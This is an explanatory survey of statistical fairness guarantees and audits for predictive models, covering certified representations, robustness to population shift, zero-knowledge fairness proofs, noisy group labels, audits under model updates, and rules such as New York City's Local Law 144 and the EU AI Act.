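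Thomas and colleagues tried the method on the entrance exam scores and grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard algorithms overestimated men's later grades and underestimated women's. Their algorithm kept the difference in average prediction error within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. They also predicted whether each student's average would be above 3.0, under five fairness criteria, including equal opportunity and equalized odds. Their algorithms reliably enforced all five, while two existing fairness methods, one of them from Fairlearn, each violated at least one. Thomas and colleagues describe these experiments as a proof of principle and do not recommend using the resulting models.

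The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to each model it returns. Suppose a task is so hard that every candidate model is unfair, and in 4% of runs the safety test wrongly passes one. The other 96% of runs return "No solution found", which counts as fair, so the algorithm satisfies its 95% guarantee even though every model it returns is unfair. A buyer who sees only a returned model and the 95% figure would be misled into thinking that the model is probably fair.

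*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that these algorithms also can't regulate an existing model that somebody else trained. A lender that buys its scores could still use the safety test. It would set the groups' thresholds using some of its records and calculate the upper bound on the gap from the rest. The lender could then check whether the correction had worked, within the limits of the sample.

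Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, use a safety test to certify data. An organization converts people's records into a new set of numbers, called a representation, which others use for their own predictions. The goal is that no model built on the representation will have a demographic parity gap above a chosen limit, ε. For yes/no predictions and two groups, they prove that the gap equals

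|Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A)

so the worst possible model is the one whose predictions follow group membership most closely. They train an adversary to predict the group, calculate an upper bound on its gap from held-out records, and release the representation only if the bound is no higher than ε.

If a candidate fails, they don't test another. Suppose an unfair candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck. With ten such candidates, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The same problem affects any company that repeats an audit until it gets a good result.

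Luo and colleagues ran the method 20 times on each of three datasets, with δ = 0.1. It kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of runs and nearly always returned a representation. Most of the six older methods they tried did not consistently keep the gap below ε. Several did so on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

The theory assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained one that may fall short of the best. The certificate's usefulness also depends on ε, the largest gap it allows between groups' acceptance rates. Experiments on an income dataset with five categories of marital status used limits from 0.16 to 0.48. A limit of 0.48 would let a lender accept 20% of one group and 68% of another.

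### Guarantees that allow for a changing population

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, note that measured gaps can vary sharply from one sample of 1,000 people to the next, and that populations change after an audit. They therefore certify the largest gap that could occur in any population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance is roughly the smallest average change to people's features that would turn one population into another.

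The simplest version lets each person's features change by up to a fixed amount. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 620, and 70% of repayers in both groups qualify. In each group, 4% of repayers are within 10 points below the threshold and another 4% are within 10 points above it. If scores can shift by up to 10 points, the worst case raises one group's rate to 74% and lowers the other's to 66%. The lender could certify a gap of at most 8 percentage points, although the measured gap is zero.

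The method assumes that outcomes and group labels are correct and that the share of each combination of group and outcome stays fixed. It therefore allows for applicants whose incomes drift, but not for a recession in which many people who would otherwise have repaid default. Ehyaei and colleagues show how to choose a distance that accounts for sampling error, but the auditor must still judge how far the population will move in future. Their analysis also assumes a deterministic classifier, so it doesn't directly cover a correction that uses random draws.

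*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training a classifier to remain stable as the mix of groups varies, whereas many earlier guarantees hold that mix fixed. Its guarantee then applies to every mix, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance where the model will operate.

### Proofs about a hidden model

Companies often treat their models as trade secrets. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets a company prove a claim about its model's fairness without revealing the model. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A company could also use such proofs to show what its model decides for everyone in a public dataset, but this is slow for large models, and the result would hold only for that dataset.

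FairZK calculates an upper bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs without running the model on anyone. It combines the model's hidden weights with two figures for each feature: the difference between the groups' averages, and the furthest that anyone's value lies from their group's average. These two figures could come from a census. The second is needed because the model isn't linear, so two groups with the same average income can have different average outputs.

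It produced a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier scheme would have needed 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

The proof shows that the company did the calculation correctly for its hidden model, but not that the census figures describe the people who apply. The bound also concerns the model's average output, while a lender usually makes each decision by comparing an applicant's output, a number between 0 and 1, with a threshold. If everyone in group 0 gets 0.51 and everyone in group 1 gets 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all of group 0 and nobody from group 1.

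FairZK also relies on a *commitment*, which works like a sealed copy of the model that the company can't later swap for another. An applicant could then check that a decision came from the model covered by the proof, but each decision would need its own separate proof, which Zhang and colleagues leave to other work.

Linking an audit to the company's decisions is valuable because many guarantees assume that the audited party is honest. Feldman and colleagues, for example, assume that Alice, the party being audited, isn't secretly using the protected attribute. A company that selects the records an auditor sees, or changes its model after the audit, can get a result that doesn't reflect how it treats applicants. An auditor can reduce this risk by drawing its own sample from the decisions the company has made.

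### Errors in outcomes and group labels

Nearly all of these methods assume the recorded data are correct. A hospital could have a valid certificate that its model predicts the cost of care with equal error rates across groups and still neglect the group whose illnesses cost less to treat.

Errors in group labels are common because organizations often have to guess people's groups. In 2019, married couples who shared their finances complained that Apple Card had given them very different credit limits. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, note that a company wanting to check for such discrimination would have had to use proxies for its customers' sex. They consider an alternative in which each person reports their group through a procedure that sometimes gives a random false answer. The company then can't be certain of any individual's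 group, but it knows how often the reports are wrong.

The false reports make gaps look smaller. Suppose 20% of reports are false and both groups have the same number of qualified people. If the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, the rate among people who report group 0 is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

and the rate among those who report group 1 is 64%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. A true gap of 8 points would appear as 4.8 and pass a 5-point test.

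Mozannar and colleagues show how to reverse the calculation. Here the auditor divides the measured gap by 0.6, which recovers the 20 points but also magnifies the sampling error, so the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many records for the same precision. The correction also requires errors that are random and occur at a known rate. Guesses based on names and addresses don't meet this condition, since a person's address may be related to both the error and the lender's decision.

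Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a model ignores the reported group, its error rates are exactly equal across the true groups whenever they are exactly equal across the reported ones. The 2016 method doesn't have this protection because it uses the group to make decisions. Mozannar and colleagues show that the ordinary correction fails with noisy group labels, and they modify it to equalize error rates across the true groups.

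Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern allow a more general kind of error in the training records but assume that the true group is known at the time of the decision. Mozannar and colleagues say this assumption makes the problem considerably simpler. The approach would suit a hospital that has unreliable old records but now asks every patient for their group directly, but not a lender that has to guess the group both in its records and when it makes a decision.

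### When the model changes after the audit

A thorough audit can take months, and the company may need to replace its model in the meantime. An earlier proposal would have forbidden any change to the model's decisions on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this would in effect prevent any meaningful update.

In this framework, the company tells the auditor which models it might adopt. The auditor estimates the current model's demographic parity gap from a sample of its decisions, then identifies which of the models the company might adopt have the same gap. The company could switch to any of those without changing the result of the audit.

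The number of records an auditor needs depends on how many different ways the proposed models could treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu prove that this measure of complexity is never larger than the corresponding one for learning a model, so an auditor can check the gap without reconstructing the model. If the company's options are unrestricted, no finite sample is enough.

Tests of the framework replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled records, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student performance data. Approved updates keep the gap as it was, so if the old model had a gap of 20 points, the new one will too. The analysis assumes that the population stays the same, and it covers demographic parity rather than equal opportunity.

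Ceross and Zhu ask whether an auditor can tell if an update has reduced a gap between groups. Suppose the original model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and the update raises one group's rate to 55%, which widens the gap by 5 points. An audit of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other overstates the original gap by about 2 points on average but estimates the new one almost correctly, so the average estimated increase is only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove this bias, so an auditor may become more confident in a wrong estimate.

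An audit's verdict also depends on the statistical method. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two common ways of building a confidence interval from the same data. One gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones and left the rest inconclusive. The other gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones, including 13 findings of a reduction that had not occurred. A company that wanted a definite answer would prefer the second method, although its intervals contained the true change less often. Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors also report each group's rates, because a gap can shrink when the better-off group does worse.

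Regular monitoring would catch some changes that a single audit misses. Narla proposes adding up the amounts by which the gap exceeds a limit in successive periods, so that a small but persistent excess triggers an alert. Narla has tested this only on a simulated shift. Monitoring equal opportunity also requires data on outcomes, and a lender may not learn for a year or more whether this month's borrowers repay.

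### Official audits and standards

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first US law to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Employers must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias every year, and they must publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Violations carry civil penalties.

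The audits compare selection rates, not true positive rates, so they can miss careless selection in one group. Selection rates are easier to measure, because an employer knows whom it selected but rarely learns how rejected candidates would have performed. The law sets no minimum for these rates, so it mainly requires disclosure.

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Combining results from different jobs could hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group has the same number of applicants for both jobs, the combined selection rate is 50% for both groups.

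The New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential ones. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective". The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

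This may change. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce rules more aggressively in general, because it has a new commissioner and more money and staff.

The European Union's AI Act regulates how providers develop and monitor AI systems but doesn't prescribe a fairness statistic. As adopted in 2024, it classes systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Providers must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, and for most high-risk uses they carry it out themselves. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act sets no maximum gap in error rates. Ceross and Zhu note that the Act also requires risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after it goes on the market.

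Much of the detail depends on technical standards, which the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Under the Act, a provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. A standard on bias could therefore determine what a provider has to measure, which the Act itself doesn't specify.

The Act also addresses the shortage of group labels. It lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, subject to safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier to measure a gap, but it doesn't settle whether a lender may apply a different threshold to each ethnic group.

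Organizations can also obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the management system, including how the organization assesses risks and reviews its AI systems. The standard sets no limit on differences in error rates, so a bank could hold the certificate while its model's true positive rates differed by 20 percentage points between groups.
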